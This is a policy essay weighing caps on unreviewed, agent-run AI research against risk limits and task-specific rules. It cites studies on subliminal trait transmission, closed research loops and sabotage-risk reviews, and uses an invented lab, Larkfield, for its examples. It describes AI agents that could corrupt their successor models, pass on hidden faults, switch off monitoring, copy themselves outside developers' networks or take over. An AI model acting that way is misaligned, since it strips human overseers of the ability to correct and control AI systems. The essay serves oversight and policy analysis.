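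The rest of the path to losing control is conjecture. Pistillo and colleagues say that misaligned agents "could plausibly influence AI training", but they cite no case in which an agent has corrupted its successor. The UK AI Security Institute tested four models in simulations, and none sabotaged safety research. No one has shown that a fault would survive several generations of models either. If each model had an 80% chance of passing its fault on, the fault would have a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of lasting five generations. That chance might be higher if a model actively protected the fault, and new faults could also appear in later generations.

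### Whether training data can carry a fault

A company could also transmit a fault that no agent meant to pass on, because developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote. In "subliminal learning", a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. They trained a second model on the paraphrases, which raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

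A person could read every one of those paraphrases and find nothing wrong. The dataset would then count as reviewed under a cap, but the trait would still pass to the next model.

Subliminal learning may be less robust than it sounds. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models on number sequences written by another model. The trained models picked up the other model's trait when the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model, but not when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended heavily on context. In one setting, the trained model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers to questions about animals, up from 9%. This fell to 13% when the researchers removed the opening instructions that the model had seen during training.

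Nief and colleagues did not test paraphrases. They also could not examine the commercial models in which others first found the effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. A fondness for wolves is a poor proxy for a hidden goal, although models in earlier experiments also passed on misaligned behaviour.

Good behaviour can also be passed on. When Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, the result came close to the released model on a safety audit. But Chen and colleagues warn that this approach needs a benchmark for each failure, and some failures have none because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. They suggest building a forecaster to predict the next model's failures from those of its predecessors.

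### What an average can hide

A company could meet almost any cap and still give a misaligned agent all the access that the misalignment cycle requires. Suppose the company has 20 equally large lines of research, and people review everything in 19 of them. The other is a closed research loop, in which agents choose the questions, do the work, check it and act on the results without a person. The company's autonomous share is only 5%, but a misaligned agent in the closed loop would have that access if the loop trains the next model.

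A lower share of autonomous work helps most when a harmful plan has to pass through many parts of the company. Suppose an agent must make five separate changes to corrupt the next model, reviewers catch 60% of the harmful changes they examine, and catching one exposes the whole plan. If 40% of tasks go unreviewed, each change has a 64% chance of getting through (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4), and all five have an 11% chance. If a cap lowers the unreviewed share to 20%, those chances fall to 52% and 4%.

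This calculation assumes that the changes are spread randomly across reviewed and unreviewed tasks. If all five are inside the closed loop, nobody reviews them and the plan always succeeds, whatever the company's total.

A cap might even encourage closed loops, because a company in a hurry would use its unreviewed allowance on long chains of experiments. Some companies are already moving toward closed loops. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, though people still directed the experiments. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has published a list of steps by which companies adopt AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote his description of step 4, in which "the loop is fully closed" and Claude starts most of the agents. Cherny placed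 Anthropic on step 3 and "pushing toward 4".

The average can also overstate the risk. If Larkfield's people reviewed 7,000 of its 10,000 tasks and the other 3,000 were formatting fixes, the laboratory's autonomous share would be 30%, which would break a 20% cap without endangering anyone.

### Capability, permissions and reversibility

The danger of unreviewed work also depends on the model that does it. If Larkfield replaced its agents with much more capable ones and kept its autonomous share at 20%, its compliance would not change, but its agents could do more harm and might hide it better. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. They worry that agents more capable than those in the Hugging Face attack might keep running outside their developer's computers, in networks that are difficult to contain.

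An agent's permissions matter as much as its autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues suggest tracking the two on a chart, with the worst risks where both are high. They compare an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that designs new models and works on their alignment. Both might work entirely without review. The first can decide only how efficiently models run, but the second could shape how a company trains and tests its next model.

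Some mistakes are also much easier to undo than others. OpenAI could pause access to its long-running model because it was still in limited internal use. A company that finds a corrupted dataset after training has to retrain the model, and it cannot recall a model that has copied itself elsewhere. People also need time to intervene. Anthropic's staff have been reading 50 transcripts a week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that a burst of 5,000 alerts would take about two years to clear at that rate, though staff would presumably work faster in an emergency.

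The table gives four invented examples at Larkfield. In each one, people review all the other tasks.

| Unreviewed work | Share of 10,000 tasks | Meets a 20% cap? | What the agents can affect | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 formatting fixes | 30% | No | The layout of code | Yes, in minutes |
| 2,000 experiments on a small model, on computers with no network connection | 20% | Yes | That model only | Yes, by deleting it |
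| 500 tasks in the line of research that trains the next model | 5% | Yes | The next model's data, rewards and tests | Only by retraining, if someone finds the fault |
| One change that switches off the monitoring of agents | 0.01% | Yes | Whatever the agents do while nobody is watching | The setting, but perhaps not its consequences |

The autonomous share is highest in the first example and lowest in the last, which is nearly the opposite of how the examples rank by danger. The examples are extreme, but a company trying to get the most from its allowance has no reason to make the work it leaves unreviewed a typical mix.

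### What a simple cap has in its favour

A regulator can enforce a cap without knowing how a disaster would happen, which is an advantage while experts disagree. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there are not yet even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. Any list of dangerous tasks depends on someone's theory of what could go wrong, and OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that such theories leave things out. A 20% cap requires people to do or examine 80% of the research, including tasks that nobody thought to list.

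A cap would also help preserve the skills people need to step in. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that as people do less AI research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. If a company had to withdraw its agents after an incident, staff who had examined most of the work could continue it, while staff who had only read summaries might not know which parts the agents had worked on.

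Responsibility may also make reviewers more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and deferred less to an automated system. But they consider approval without comprehension "meaningless", so the benefit depends on reviewers understanding the work, which can be tested by planting faults. People keep their skills only in the areas where they still work, and a company-wide cap still allows closed loops, where their understanding would fade first.

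A single percentage also treats all companies alike. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that badly designed powers to slow AI research could instead let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Officials would still judge which reviews were real, but they would judge one task at a time, and a second inspector could examine the same tasks and disagree.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

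Some of these arguments for and against a cap came up in interviews that Severin Field held with AI researchers in August and September 2025. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. According to the abstract, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In one of the study's charts, Bodkin and colleagues count only 14 who rated it a serious or primary risk.

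The researchers disagreed about red lines, which Field and colleagues defined for them as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Many of the researchers' answers also apply to percentage caps, which the interviewers did not ask about.

One doubt was that a limit precise enough to measure may not track the danger. A vague line such as "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure, but as a forecasting researcher put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. For example, a cap of 20% of tasks would allow the closed loop that makes up 5% of a company's work, which could still be dangerous.

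Researchers also had doubts about enforcement. One at a frontier company expected that getting people to verify their compliance would be "a nightmare", and some thought it would require unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried about timing, since a threshold set too early might hold back useful work and one set too late would be useless when people needed it. One researcher thought any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without much happening. Adjusting the cap as the evidence changes avoids part of this problem but leads to arguments over each adjustment.

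A former employee of a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and the same argument could be made for caps. A crude rule misses a great deal, but everyone can see what the rule is and whether an official has bent it.

Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked. One wanted "mandatory reporting and monitoring" so that people could make informed decisions as AI developed. A cap would also require reporting, because a regulator cannot enforce one without detailed reports on who reviewed what. The disagreement is over whether a company should have to stop when those reports show a particular number.

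The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and referrals. One person identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

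### A limit on risk instead

If the aim is to avoid losing control, a government could limit that risk directly. AI Futures Project proposes a ceiling on the risk, for example 1% a month. Several outside assessors, each with the access of an employee, would estimate the risk, and the government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the ceiling.

The project reaches 1% from assumptions that it offers only as an example. At full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to get from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every mental task. An irreversible AI takeover would have a 75% chance of happening at that pace, and careful regulation could reduce this to about 40% without letting China take the lead. There are three frontier companies. If each creates a risk r every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one of them causes a takeover is

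1 − (1 − r)^(3 × 18) = 0.40

so r is about 0.9%, which rounds to 1%.

The result depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If slowing down stretched the 18 months to 30, a steady 1% a month from each company would add up to a total risk of about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of just under 0.6% a month per company. The project also expects less risk early in the period than late, so it would set the maximum for any single month above the average.

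Even 1% is very high by the standards of other industries, as the project acknowledges. United States aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the catastrophe would be far worse than a plane crash.

A limit on risk fits the aim better than a cap because it rewards whatever makes the company safer. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, the company could still satisfy a cap as long as people reviewed enough of the research. Under a risk limit, the assessors would raise their risk estimate until the company withdrew the model or found a way to contain it. The company could also lower its estimated risk by using a safer but less efficient kind of model, or by paying for better monitoring. It would have no reason to use reviewers'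 time on formatting fixes. The closed loop that trains the next model would count heavily toward the estimate, even if it were a small share of the research.

Nobody can measure the risk, so whether a company complies could depend on how the assessors' estimates are weighted. Suppose one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.2% and another at 5%. With equal weights the average is 2.6%, and the company breaks the 1% limit. If the first assessor's estimate gets 90% of the weight, the average is 0.68%, and the company complies. AI Futures Project would use the same weights for every company, which would prevent the most obvious favouritism, but the government would still choose the assessors. It would be hard to prove that an assessor had biased an estimate under pressure from a company, or from a government that wanted to punish a company it disliked.

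Assessors would also have to agree on what they were estimating. A takeover might happen gradually, and the project's example thresholds range from a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centre to the deaths of more than a billion people. Governments might have lost the power to respond by the time a late threshold was crossed, but an early one is harder to agree on.

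Outside reviews of companies' risk judgements already exist, but not in the form this limit would need. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was "very low but not negligible". A regulator could not tell from that wording whether the risk was above or below 1% a month.

### When to combine a cap with specific limits

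Limits on particular tasks address known dangers. A government can reserve major decisions for people and require review of nearly everything that affects training, safety tests or monitoring. A general cap adds protection if the list of restricted tasks is incomplete.

Larkfield leaves 4,000 tasks unreviewed, including 100 of its 1,000 consequential ones. Suppose a specific rule makes people review those 100. The other 3,900 are supposedly routine, but suppose 1% of them, or 39, are dangerous in ways nobody foresaw. A 20% cap would require people to review 1,900 more tasks. If inspectors chose these at random, people would examine about 19 of the 39. At an hour per task, that is 100 hours of review for each dangerous task examined, and reviewers would still miss some faults. That much review may be worthwhile if one such task could corrupt the next model, but not if the worst it could do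 is break a file converter.

If Larkfield chose the 1,900 tasks itself, it would probably pick the ones that are quickest to review, and people might examine none of the 39. A cap meant to catch unforeseen dangers should therefore let inspectors choose some of the work that people review.

The case for adding a cap is strongest when agents are taking on new kinds of work faster than regulators can update the list, or when harm could build up from many small changes that each look routine. It is weaker when the remaining unreviewed work runs on isolated computers, with few permissions and results that are easy to discard.

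Neither a general cap nor a list of tasks necessarily prevents a closed loop, because agents could run a whole line of research through tasks that each look routine. A separate rule could bar a company from using the results of any line of research to train a model until a person has examined the experiments behind them. If agents ran one of a company's 20 equally sized lines of research and the company used the results unexamined, it would break this rule even though its autonomous share was only 5%.
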